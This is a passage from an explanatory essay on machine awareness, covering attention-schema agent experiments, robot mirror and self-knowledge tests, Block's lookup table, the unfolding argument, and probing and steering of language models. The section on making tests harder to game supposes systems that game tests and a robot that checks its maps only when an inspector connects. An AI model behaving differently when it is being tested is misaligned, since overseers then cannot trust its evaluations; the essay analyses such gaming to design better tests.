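A model can be wrong about what it represents. Someone who has lost an arm may still feel it because the brain still models it. Similarly, the brain's attention schema might fail to register that the brain is attending to something, and the person would then attend to it without being aware of it. If a light flickers at the edge of the driver's vision, his attention may go to it automatically, and he may react faster to the next thing that appears there. But if his schema doesn't register the shift, he will say he noticed nothing.

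Graziano and his colleagues also predict that if the schema helps the brain control attention, people should have little control over their attention to things they are unaware of. *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (Wilterson and Graziano, 2021) cites experiments that fit this prediction. When a stimulus that people are unaware of draws their attention, they can't hold their attention on it even if it matters for their task, or suppress their attention to it if it is a distraction.

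But global workspace theory can explain these results too, without an attention schema. If a stimulus never reaches the processes that make plans, as the theory proposes, those processes can't direct attention to it, whether or not the brain has a model of attention.

An agent with an attention schema still has to compare what it perceives now with what it perceived before to become aware of a change. The pedestrians who gave directions were attending to the man in front of them, and presumably their brains modelled this correctly, but they missed the swap. On Graziano's theory, they would have become aware of it only if their brains had registered the difference between the two men, attended to that difference, and modelled that attention.

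### A spotlight and a falling ball

Graziano appeals to the control engineering principle that a system controls something better if it has a model of what it controls. Conant and Ashby's theorem is too weak to prove this for attention, so Wilterson and Graziano tested it with an artificial agent.

The agent played a video game on a grid of 10 by 10 pixels. A ball fell from the top row to the bottom in ten steps, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and the agent had to catch it with a paddle three pixels wide. The picture was clear only inside a spotlight of 3 by 3 pixels, which the agent could move by one pixel per step in any direction. Outside the spotlight, random noise turned half of the pixels black, which hid the ball. The spotlight started on the ball, and the agent had to keep it there.

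The attention schema was a second grid that showed only the position of the spotlight. The agent was a neural network with three layers of 200 units and a memory of the current game. Wilterson and Graziano trained five copies of it on 150,000 games each.

The agent gained half a point for each step with the ball in the spotlight and lost half a point for each step without it, so a perfect tracking score over 10 steps was 5. With the schema, it learned to score about 3.5, which means it kept the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 steps. An agent that never had the schema scored only about 0.4, or about 5.4 steps, including the first, which required no tracking. The agent with the schema also caught about 70% of the balls, and the one without it caught far fewer.

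Switching off the schema after training also lowered the score sharply. This result is less informative, because any network will do badly when it loses an input it has learned to rely on.

One objection is that the agent without a schema simply didn't know where its spotlight was. Wilterson and Graziano reply that it already had this information, since the spotlight is the clear patch in a noisy picture. This is roughly right, because nine noisy pixels can form 512 patterns and only 10 have at most one black pixel, so a noisy patch looks as clear as the spotlight only about 2% of the time. But the grid has dozens of overlapping patches, and some will look clear by chance. The second grid gave the agent the exact position directly. It may have helped by adding information, by making existing information easier to use, or both.

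The experimenters' program supplied this description of the agent's attention, but the agent had to learn how the spotlight's position related to its own moves, the ball and the rewards. Wilterson and Graziano count this knowledge as a second, predictive part of the schema. They accept that a larger network, or one with more training, might not have needed the second grid.

Later work supports the idea that the schema saves the agent from inferring its own attention. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) found that an agent with an additional resource can develop a schema there without having it built in. The schema was more useful when the agent could not easily infer the state of its attention from what it was attending to. It also helped more at intermediate levels of noise. A plausible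 reason is that the agent hardly needs a spotlight when there is little noise, and can easily find the clear patch when there is a lot.

### Agents that have to predict each other

Graziano's theory also predicts that modelling one's own attention helps with understanding other people's. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, tested this with teams of agents, comparing five kinds of agent. The first kind had attention but no further control module. The next three also had a network with a memory, placed before, after or alongside the attention mechanism. In the fifth kind, this network was a schema that learned to predict the result of the agent's attention and could switch parts of that attention off.

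In one game, the team had to avoid ghosts and lost points for every ghost in view. In another, two agents had to clean a maze as quickly as possible. Agents with a schema did best in both, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. They show its size only in graphs. Because every comparison involved a team, the experiments can't show whether the schema helped each agent control its own attention or predict its partner. Liu and colleagues left testing whether the schema could represent another agent's attention for future work.

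Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested something close to this in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks first learned to sort pictures, for example golf balls from garbage trucks. Some networks had a schema much like that of Liu and colleagues, and predicting their own attention made up 5% of their training goal. The researchers then recorded the attention patterns of some networks (the senders) and made a scrambled copy of each pattern. Other networks (the receivers) had to learn to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones, a task in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

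| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

On average, a schema in the sender raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, while a schema in the receiver raised it by only 6. Almost all of that 6-point gain came from pairs in which the sender also had a schema. When the sender had none, the gain was less than 2 points, which could be chance. So the schema mainly made a network easier for others to read, and it hardly helped the network read those without a schema.

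Farrell and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that networks trained to predict their own internal activity become simpler and more regular. If they are right, a network can model its attention well by making it monotonous. A guard who always watches the same door can predict his attention perfectly, but he will miss a burglar who comes in through the window.

A simpler explanation is also possible. The schema's switches set some attention values to zero, and for networks with a schema, the experimenters recorded the values after the switches had acted. Patterns with many zeros may be easier to tell from scrambled copies, whether or not the sender can predict anything. Testing a sender with the same switches but no training in self-prediction would help settle this.

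The schema made no significant difference to how well the networks sorted pictures, either at first or when they had to learn a new set. Farrell and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit is specific to judging attention and doesn't come from having a more complex network. But the result also means that the schema didn't noticeably improve a network's use of its own attention, and in Graziano's theory that improvement is the schema's main purpose. Perhaps the pictures were too easy to sort for better control of attention to matter.

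In a last experiment, two networks coloured a picture together. On each turn they chose pixels without knowing each other's choice, and both received the same reward:

reward = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × pixels chosen by both)

The reward for 20 new pixels is 10 if the networks' choices don't overlap, but only 3.7 if one pixel overlaps. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a schema, 1.91 for pairs in which only one did, and 1.76 for pairs in which neither did. Pairs with two schemas earned about 16% more than pairs with none and had about 6% fewer overlapping pixels.

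In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema learned to colour few pixels and its partner learned to colour many. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner could predict the network with the schema, but not the other way round. However, a network that colours very few pixels is easy to avoid even if its partner can't predict where it will colour next.

### The ASTOUND chatbot

ASTOUND, one of the eight European awareness projects, set out to build an attention schema into a chatbot. Its design combines the attention layers of a language model with a long-term memory and the schema. Della Santina and colleagues describe a plan for the chatbot to predict where its own attention and its user's will go next. The project's hypothesis is that this will "unambiguously improve performance" in understanding language. Their account covers the chatbot's aims and design but includes no measurements.

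Confirming the hypothesis would not settle whether the chatbot was aware. ASTOUND also uses "awareness" for the quality that lets a system hold a coherent conversation, suited to its context, over a long period. A chatbot might do that without a model of its attention, and having such a model might not make it converse well. A better test would compare two versions of the chatbot that differ only in the schema, and ask both about their attention as well as the conversation.

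### What a useful model leaves open

Suppose a motorised security camera sends its angle to the program that steers it, and this signal helps the program follow a burglar more smoothly. The camera also records the centre of its picture in more detail than the edges, so it has a simple form of attention and a signal describing where that attention is. Nobody would conclude from the smoother tracking that the camera is aware of the burglar.

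Graziano's theory claims that an attention schema helps to control attention, and that people's reports of awareness come from the schema. The agent experiments test only the first claim. They give the theory some support, because if a schema had been useless, Graziano would have had no explanation for why brains evolved one. But someone can accept every result and still reject the claim about reports of awareness.

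Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to the question of whether their agent is conscious. They imagine extracting everything it contains about attention and putting it into words. This would produce a description of a thing that is neither the ball nor the paddle, that moves, and that has to be on the ball for the agent to do well. They think people describe their own consciousness in a similar way. But the agent can't produce this description itself. An experimenter would have to do it, just as a biologist has to state the reason for the cuckoo chick's behaviour.

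Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) argue in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, apply to networks of fewer than ten neurons. If an attention schema is just a map of where a system's enhanced processing occurs, a tiny circuit could have one. For example, two units might receive signals from the left and right aisles, a third might amplify the stronger signal, and a fourth might register which side that is and stop the third from switching back and forth. Doerig and colleagues accept that Graziano requires more, because the model has to depict attention as something ethereal. But he then needs to specify what counts as such a model, or we can't use the theory to tell which animals and machines have one.

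Graziano replied in *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?* that an attention schema is not "a magical amulet that produces consciousness". He imagines a perfect speech engine that translates any information into English, and connects it to three machines:

- The first has a model that contains only the current direction of its attention. The engine produces something like "Over here! Over there!" and nothing about consciousness.
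- The second has a richer model, which depicts attention as a moray eel darting about. The engine reports an eel.
- The third has no attention at all, but its self-model depicts a subtle, nonphysical essence with all the properties people ascribe to consciousness. The engine reports that the machine is conscious.

So Graziano's criterion is what the self-model depicts. A separate hypothesis is that such a model evolved because it helps to control attention, and he thinks the evidence for this is growing.

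This excludes the tiny circuit, but it also excludes the agent with the spotlight, whose second grid contains only a position. It also makes the third machine a poor guide to functional awareness, since that machine selects nothing for deeper processing and might have no information about the warehouse, yet would claim to be conscious. This may well explain why people make such claims, but it doesn't explain what it takes to be aware of a pallet.

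A more useful part of Graziano's account is that people's thought and speech have access to some of what the schema contains. The fourth unit of the circuit affects only the third, and the agent's second grid serves only to move a spotlight and a paddle. If we required that a system's memory, planning and reports could all draw on its attention schema, we would exclude both the circuit and the agent without requiring a machine to believe in a nonphysical essence.

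Even this may be too strict. A robot that compares its maps, replans and warns the fleet might have no model of its attention, and it is hard to see what it lacks with respect to the pallet. Such a model would make a difference when the robot has noticed nothing. Suppose the robot drives down an aisle reading shelf labels, and a dispatcher then asks whether the floor was clear. A robot without the model finds no obstacle in its records and answers yes. Keeping a log of where its camera had pointed wouldn't change the answer, because the camera did point down the aisle. A robot that could use a model of its attention would take into account that it had been attending to the labels. It could then reply that it might have missed something on the floor, or go back and look.

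## Robots that passed self-awareness tests, and systems with identical behaviour

Graziano's third machine would claim to be conscious even if it had no information about its surroundings, so a machine's description of itself is poor evidence of awareness. Tests in which the subject has to find out something about itself look more promising. Psychologists and philosophers have designed such tests for animals and imaginary robots, and several real machines have passed versions of them.

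### Gallup's marks

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup reported an experiment on whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror. He gave each chimpanzee a mirror for ten days, then anaesthetised the animal and painted a red mark above one eye and another on the opposite ear. The dye had no smell and did not irritate the skin, and the chimpanzees could not see the marks without a mirror. After waking, they hardly touched the marks until Gallup brought the mirror back, and then they touched them repeatedly.

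Chimpanzees that had never lived with a mirror did not touch the marks when they saw their reflections, so the dye alone could not have drawn the attention of those that did. Monkeys with plenty of mirror experience did not touch the marks either. Gallup inferred that the chimpanzees that passed had connected the face in the mirror with their own bodies, and so must have some concept of themselves.

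His inference assumes that a chimpanzee has no easier way to connect a red patch in the mirror with its own forehead. That may be reasonable for an animal that nobody trained for the test, but a robot's builder can supply an easier way.

### Two robots at the mirror

Nico was a humanoid robot at Yale University with cameras for eyes and a jointed metal arm. *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, by Gold and Scassellati, describes an early self-recognition method in which the robot used the delay between its actions and the movements it saw to identify the movements it had caused. The robot could mistake a person's movement for its own if the person happened to move at the same moment. By 2009 Gold and Scassellati had a probabilistic method that was less prone to this error.

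With the newer method, Nico first watched its own arm and learned how the movement it saw depended on its motor commands. It could then compare explanations for anything that moved in front of it, such as that the moving thing was Nico itself or somebody else. Suppose Nico's image moves or rests when its arm does in 95% of seconds, and a stranger does so by chance in 50%. Each match then multiplies the odds that the image is Nico by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. If the odds start even, ten matches raise them to about 600 to 1, but nine matches and one mismatch raise them only to about 32 to 1.

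Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot* called Nico the first machine capable of identifying its own reflection, but also quoted Scassellati describing the method as "this dumb simple algorithm". The method does not depend on Nico's appearance. If a warehouse dispatcher sent identical commands to two robots at the same instant, each would match the other's movements as well as a mirror image does. *Research and Development of Conscious Robot*, which describes mirror experiments with small robots, reports that the delay in sending control signals to another robot was an important factor in whether a robot could tell the other one from itself.

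Nico also did not have to find a mark. Justin Hart later taught it to work out where objects were from their reflections. He told Science Illustrated, in *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror*, that his test was about spatial reasoning and differed from Gallup's.

A simulated robot called Cogito did find and remove a mark. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015), list the statements from which it reasoned. In plain English, they include:

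- If I see another agent perform the same action as me at the same time, and this happens twice, the other agent is my reflection.
- If my reflection has a red splotch on its head, so do I.
- I do not want a splotch.
- Wiping my forehead will remove it.

A further rule for turning wishes into actions let the program prove that it should wipe its forehead. Cogito's behaviour was closer to the chimpanzees' than Nico's was, but Cogito learned less. Nico learned from experience how its commands affected what it saw, whereas Cogito's programmers gave it the connection between reflection and body that Gallup wanted to test for.

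The engineer Pentti Haikonen argued in 2007 that very simple machinery can pass the mirror test, so passing it does not demonstrate self-consciousness. For example, a toy could flash a lamp at random, compare the flashes it detects with the ones it sends, and wipe its front whenever the two match and its camera picks up something red. The toy would need only a handful of parts, and it would use the fact that the mark was on its own body for nothing except wiping it off.

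### The robot that heard its own voice

The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a harder test in 2005. Three robots each receive one of five pills. Three of the pills do nothing, and the other two leave a robot unable to speak. The tester asks each robot which kind it took and accepts an answer only if it comes with a proof. Bringsjord and colleagues tried this with three small humanoid robots of a commercial model called NAO:

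1. The tester taps each robot on the head, in place of giving it a pill. Two of the robots are now mute, but none of the three has any information about which.
2. The tester asks, "Which pill did you receive?"
3. Each robot runs a program that tries to prove that it did not take a silencing pill. All three attempts fail, because the robots lack the necessary information.
4. Each robot tries to say "I don't know". Two make no sound. The third hears itself and records that it has spoken.
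5. The third robot tries the proof again, succeeds, and announces that it now knows.

A robot that takes a silencing pill cannot speak afterwards. This robot spoke afterwards, so it did not take one.

The programmers supplied the rule about silencing pills, the fact that the robot had taken one kind or the other, the order of events, and the rules of reasoning. They admit choosing the form of one of these rules to make the inference easier in this example. To translate the tester's question into logic, they also told the system that receiving a pill meant swallowing it and that the tester wanted to know what the robot knew when it answered.

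In an earlier, simulated version, Bringsjord and colleagues supplied even more. The program gave the robot the statement that it had said "I don't know", so the robot did not have to work out from a sound that it had spoken. The tester then had to repeat the question, because the new statement did not restart the proof. They acknowledge that a robot that heard a voice would still have to conclude that the voice was its own, or that of a very good imitator. They report that the physical robot could hear itself, but do not describe how it recognised its voice.

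That step matters because knowing that someone did something differs from knowing that you did it yourself. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was in his own trolley. He had known that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to deal with it only when he knew it was him. The robots' logic had a symbol for this first-person knowledge, and in the simulation the statement about speaking already contained that symbol.

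A robot could solve Floridi's puzzle without any information about its own voice. Only two of the five pills silence a robot, so if both neighbours stay silent when they should have answered, they must have taken those two, and the robot can infer that it did not. A tester could check whether a robot distinguishes its own voice by muting just one of the three and letting them answer by raising an arm. If the muted robot treated every "I don't know" as its own, it would hear a neighbour say it and wrongly conclude that it could speak.

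News reports presented the result as a sign of self-consciousness. *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, called this a gross exaggeration because the robots needed only some familiar patterns of reasoning and a memory of what they had said. It added that self-observation is probably necessary for self-consciousness but not sufficient.

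Bringsjord was stricter still. He does not believe that any of his robots are self-conscious, because he thinks that self-consciousness requires felt experience and that no machine can have it. He wanted to replace a philosophical question with the engineering question of whether a robot can pass a well-defined test. In an email to The Christian Science Monitor, quoted in *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness*, he stressed how much this test requires, including a proof to go with the behaviour and something that corresponds to the word "I". The robot met those requirements, but its success mainly shows that it could draw a conclusion from what its programmers had given it and what its microphone picked up.

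### Making a test harder to game

The roboticist Alan Winfield considered how to measure self-awareness in machines in Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012). He began with a deliberately low standard, under which a system is minimally self-aware if it monitors an internal property and reacts appropriately when that property changes. A robot that turns on a warning lamp when its battery is low would qualify, and so would any car with a fuel light. He reserved a higher level for robots that use a model of themselves to simulate actions before performing them.

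If we built the system, we can easily check whether it meets the minimal definition. Otherwise we have to infer this from behaviour, as we infer thirst from an animal's visits to a watering hole. Winfield's next example shows how unreliable such inferences can be. A robot could compare the view from its camera with a stored picture of itself and light a lamp to signal "that's me!" whenever they match. It would appear to recognise itself in a mirror, but the lamp would also light for a poster of the robot. He concluded that we have to examine the mechanism, and that no single test could cover every level of self-awareness.

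Winfield's imaginary robot games the mirror test, much as a script that prints "this aisle has changed" at every obstacle games a test that relies on reports. This can happen without any intent to cheat. A builder honestly trying to pass a test, or a training process that rewards passing it, may arrive at a shortcut first.

One remedy is to vary the tasks. Suppose a script handles half of the situations a tester might choose. If the tester draws 20 situations at random, the script will pass all of them about once in a million attempts. A script that handles 99% of the situations will pass all 20 about 82% of the time, so varied tests are much better at catching narrow scripts than thorough ones. The tester also needs a wide range of situations to draw from, since Nico would still pass if tested with twenty mirrors of different sizes.

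Changing a condition that the builder took for granted often reveals more. People can recognise themselves in yesterday's photograph, but Nico cannot, because its method matches movements and nothing in a photograph moves. This failure doesn't prove that Nico lacks all self-recognition, any more than failing in the dark would, but it does show that Nico's ability consists only of matching movements.

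Unannounced tests help catch systems that behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to apply their full pollution controls only when they detected an official emissions test, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel. Researchers had already measured far higher emissions from some of the cars on ordinary roads. A warehouse robot might likewise compare its maps only when an inspector's tablet is connected.

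Finally, a tester can inspect how the system reached its answer. Floridi's demand for a proof does this to a limited extent, since it rules out lucky guesses. But a proof only shows how the conclusion follows from the premises, and in the simulated version of the puzzle the programmers had supplied the important premise. Betting tests have a similar weakness, because a system needs only a second threshold to bet sensibly. The tester would therefore have to trace the premise or the bet back to the state that produced it, and would need some idea of what sort of state to look for.

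Varied, novel and unannounced tests are harder to game because the builder must prepare for more situations. But a builder could, in principle, prepare for all of them.

### A table with every answer

In 1981 Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further remark, it looks for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but it would only be searching a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it and not only on the behaviour.

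A similar table could run the warehouse robot. Suppose the robot receives one reading per second, "blocked" or "clear", for five minutes, and then chooses a route. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 300 readings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 20 billion entries.

If the table existed, it would have information about changes, since the entry the robot finds would depend on whether the aisle went from clear to blocked. The robot would respond to the change too. But each entry would work like a separate reflex. No part of the robot would combine the aisle's closure with the urgency of an order, because the programmers would have combined them in advance for every case. So the table would lack what made the car's route planner seem different from twelve fixed wires, although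 no test of the robot's behaviour over those five minutes could show this.

One could object that nobody can build the table, so behaviour remains a good guide to any machine we will actually meet, and this objection has some merit. A robot with a terabyte of memory can store 8 × 10¹² bits. Even at one bit per entry, it could hold a table for 42 readings but not for 43. If it behaves well over five minutes of unpredictable readings, it must be choosing its actions by some more compact method.

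A compact method need not be impressive, though. A thermostat can handle any of the 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of "too cold" and "too hot" with a single switch. The size of the table therefore rules out using a lookup table to pass a long test, but it doesn't show which other mechanism a successful machine uses.

### A loop and a chain

Other substitutes are far smaller than Block's table. For example, suppose a fire door that can close off an aisle starts out open. Every second, a sensor sends 1 if the door has just opened or shut and 0 if it has not moved. A circuit can work out whether the door is now shut from whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (their parity).

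One way to build the circuit is with a single logic gate that outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Its inputs are the latest reading and its own output from one second earlier, which starts at 0. For the readings 1, 0, 1, 1, its outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, so the door ends up shut. The circuit is recurrent, meaning that its output loops back to affect what it does next.

To unfold the loop over four seconds, an engineer uses four copies of the gate in a row. The first copy receives 0 and the first reading. Each later copy receives the output of the copy before it and the next reading. Signals now travel in one direction only, and no gate ever affects itself, so the circuit is feedforward. Each copy receives exactly what the single gate received in the corresponding second, and therefore produces the same output. The final outputs agree for all 16 possible sequences:

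| Number of 1s | Sequences | Loop | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1111 | 0 | 0 |

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of equivalence against theories that identify consciousness with a pattern of connections, mainly the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. That theory measures consciousness by Φ ("phi"), which is calculated from how the parts of a system affect one another. Feedforward systems always have a Φ of zero, and recurrent ones, as Doerig and colleagues describe the theory, always have a Φ above zero. On this theory, the loop would have a trace of consciousness and the chain would have none, although they give the same answers about the door.

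The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists have to rely on physical measurements, which in research on consciousness rest on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Internal workings cannot serve as evidence of consciousness in advance, because how they relate to consciousness is what scientists want to find out.

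Suppose surgeons replaced the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. She would still say she enjoyed the sound of rain. If defenders of the theory accept that she hears it consciously, consciousness doesn't require recurrence, and the theory is false. If they deny it, no report from her or anyone else could count for or against the theory, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that it is no longer scientific.

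An engineer can also raise a network's Φ without changing what the network does, by inserting a highly recurrent device followed by a feedforward part that undoes its effect. Doerig and colleagues describe a network that, according to integrated information theory, would be smelling ham while reporting that it saw a cat.

### A dilemma for every criterion

Doerig and colleagues thought their argument didn't apply to theories based on function. A global workspace, for example, doesn't need loops. A feedforward network can preserve information by copying it from each layer to the next, and other processes can read it at any layer.

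Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem extends to almost every current theory of consciousness. To test a theory, researchers compare what it predicts from a system's internal workings with what they infer from the system's reports or behaviour. If the internal workings can vary while the behaviour stays the same, then for any system where the prediction matches the inference, there is another that behaves identically but for which the theory predicts something different. The theory is wrong about at least one of the two systems, unless the reports are misleading.

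A theorist can avoid a mismatch between predictions and behaviour by deriving the predictions from the behaviour itself, for example by saying that being conscious simply means behaving as if conscious. But no possible experiment could count against that theory, so confirming it would tell us nothing.

Whether workspace theories avoid the problem facing integrated information theory depends on what "function" means. If it means only the relation between inputs and outputs, a table with the same outputs performs the function, and the theory implies that the table is conscious. If it means how information moves inside the system, a table can replace the workspace without changing the outputs, and the problem remains. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) adds a substitute at the opposite extreme from the table, the shortest program that produces the same outputs, which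 may contain nothing that resembles the original program's workspace.

The same choice arises for functional awareness. A tester who looks for a self-model or a feedback loop is judging structure, and may reach opposite verdicts on two robots that behave identically. Noticing changes and acting on them flexibly is a behavioural criterion, so a tester who judges only from outside will have to accept that Block's table meets it.

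One response is to trust reports only when they come from humans. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published defence of integrated information theory, according to which it is fair to use what we know about how humans work inside when comparing a human with a black box. Kleiner and Hoel object that a non-human's behaviour would then carry no information, so if an octopus acted as though it were in pain but a theory predicted that it felt none, scientists would have to believe the theory. This method also cannot give us a criterion for robots, because it ignores what they do.

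In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) further object that integrated information theory undermines its own grounds. The theory starts from people's reports about their own experience, but it implies that consciousness can vary without affecting those reports, which would make them untrustworthy.

### Size, memory and learning

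Another possible reply is that the substitutes are impractical, because feedforward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones to do the same job. Doerig and colleagues agree and think this explains why brains, which have to fit inside skulls, have so many recurrent connections. On their view, recurrence may be a good sign of consciousness in humans without being consciousness itself.

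The cost also depends on the substitute. The table shows what each version of the door circuit would need.

| Circuit | For 4 readings | For 300 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1 gate | 1 gate |
| Chain | 4 gates | 300 gates |
| Table of answers | 16 entries | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries |

An engineer could easily build the chain of 300 gates, so limits on resources rule out the table but not the chain. Anyone who proposes a criterion that requires loops would still have to explain what the chain is missing.

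The chain does have one clear defect, which is that it has only four gates and cannot take in a fifth reading, while the loop can. Hoel makes the more general point that a fixed table or network always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a system that learns may respond differently the next time. A fixed system therefore cannot stand in for a learner in experiments that test learning. Hoel proposes that consciousness requires continual learning, which would protect theories based on learning from objections that rely on this particular kind of substitute.

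He then argues that current language models are not conscious, in roughly these steps:

1. Once a company releases a basic language model, its internal connections no longer change.
2. A network with a single hidden layer could produce practically the same outputs, and so could a table.
3. No informative theory could count the table as conscious, because it has nothing relevant except its outputs.
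4. If a theory counts the model as conscious because of some property that the table lacks, the substitution refutes it, since the behaviour is the same without that property.
5. So no theory that is both informative and testable can count the model as conscious.

A model can use what someone told it earlier in a conversation. Hoel replies that the system feeds the whole conversation back into the model with every new message, which changes the record but not the model. He applies his argument only to basic models after release, not during training. He treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

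The fifth step implies that language models are not conscious only if we assume that some informative, testable theory of consciousness is true. Hoel states this assumption, but someone who doubts it can accept every step and still not know whether the models are conscious.

Hoel's treatment of memory also raises a difficulty. If a robot contains both Block's table and a recorder, its response to a reading will depend on its past, and from the outside it will seem to learn. Hoel allows that a substitute which changes its own internal memory is a learner, so the table with a recorder must be one too, although it still only looks up answers. If he requires more of learning, he has to say what must happen inside the learner, and a critic can then look for a substitute that behaves the same way without that happening.

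Continual learning seems too strong a requirement for functional awareness. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to compare its maps, and an engineer then switches off all further learning but leaves its working memory on. Soon afterwards, the robot finds a pallet in an aisle that was clear an hour earlier, replans its route and warns the fleet, exactly as it would have done before. This takes memory, but no change in how the robot processes information. Without further learning, the robot would be worse off only when it met something its existing methods could not handle.

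### Opening the machine

The loop and the chain behave identically over four seconds, but they can respond differently to a small intervention. Suppose an engineer forces the loop's only gate and the chain's second gate to output 0 throughout. For the readings 0, 0, 0, 1, the loop now ends at 0, while the chain still ends at 1 because its last two gates work normally.

Doerig and colleagues would accept this result but deny that it shows which circuit is conscious. They treat brain stimulation, for instance through electrodes, as another input, so a suitable feedforward network could reproduce its effects on a person's reports. They also hold that looking directly at the mechanism doesn't help unless we already know which mechanisms matter. Kleiner rejected that premise in a separate reply and argued that the unfolding argument fails without it.

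The premise is much less plausible for awareness in the functional sense, because we can observe whether a piece of information is available for a new use, whereas we can't observe an experience directly. Suppose a robot that plans from a map behaves identically to one that runs on Block's table, and an engineer wants both to switch off the lights in any closed aisle. In the first robot, she can connect a lighting program to the map's entry for the aisle. In the second, no single state stands for the aisle being closed, so she would have to add an instruction to an astronomical number of table entries.

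The table's programmers might have prepared for the lights, but as with the car and its hotel-booking program, the engineer can always ask for a use that nobody foresaw. Each new use requires a single new connection in the first robot and a new set of table entries in the second. She can check this difference in how the robots work without relying on anything they say.

By this standard, the loop and the chain hardly differ. Both have a wire that carries the current state of the door, and a lighting program could use either, although in the chain a different wire carries it each second. So a functional criterion can exclude Block's table without requiring feedback loops. The criterion is easiest to apply when an engineer has labelled the robot's map. A language model learns its own internal states, so researchers first have to find which ones carry the information.

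## Language models that hold information they do not report

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train it further to answer as an assistant, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. The model's internal states don't come with labels, but researchers can record all of them, change any of them and run the same conversation again. Blindsight researchers couldn't do this with their patients' brains, so they had to infer what the brains had registered from the patients' guesses.

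A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. A series of layers adjusts these lists, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer turns them into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's internal activity.

### What a probe can show

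Suppose a language model reads messages from warehouse staff, and we want to know whether it registers that an aisle is closed. We could collect 1,000 messages, half of which imply a closed aisle, and record the activity in one layer as a list of numbers as the model reads each one. We then train a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is high for closed aisles and low for open ones, even for messages the probe wasn't trained on, the activity contains information about whether the aisle is closed. A probe that is right 90% of the time for both closed and open aisles recovers about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

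Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. The experimenters built the probe, and using it to read the model's activity is like opening the warehouse robot's unread log. The model might carry the information through every layer and still choose the same words it would have chosen without it.

To find out, experimenters have to change the activity and see whether the output changes, much as an engineer could change a leg's length in the four-legged robot's self-model. In "Amnesic Probing" (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this by removing whatever a probe could read:

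new activity = activity − (activity · w) × w

Here w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and activity · w is the probe's total. Suppose the activity is two numbers, 3 and 1, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The total is 2.6, and the formula changes the activity to 1.44 and −1.08, which makes the total 0. The total becomes 0 for every other input too, so the probe can no longer distinguish open aisles from closed ones. Elazar and colleagues then trained a new probe on the remaining activity, removed the information that probe used, and repeated this until no probe of this kind did better than guessing. They tried this with grammatical information in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. How accurately a probe could detect a property did not predict how much worse BERT performed without it.

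Experimenters can also add a direction to the activity, which they call steering. Adding or removing a direction can do unintended damage, because a single direction may serve several purposes. Removing one may also leave a second copy of the information elsewhere in the activity.

### Adding a concept to a model's activity

Steering makes it possible to test whether a model can report on its own states, because the experimenter knows what the right answer is. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models in this way at Anthropic:

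1. He asked the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activity just before it answered. Subtracting the average for many other words left a direction for bread.
2. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials, he added the direction for bread to one layer while the model read the last part of the question and answered.

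A model steered toward bread tends to talk about bread anyway, and could then infer from its own words that something had happened. A trial therefore counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Lindsey wanted such a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through the model's internal processes, not through its earlier output. He also wanted the model to represent the state as a state, as "a thought about bread" and not just as bread. His experiments give only indirect evidence of this last condition.

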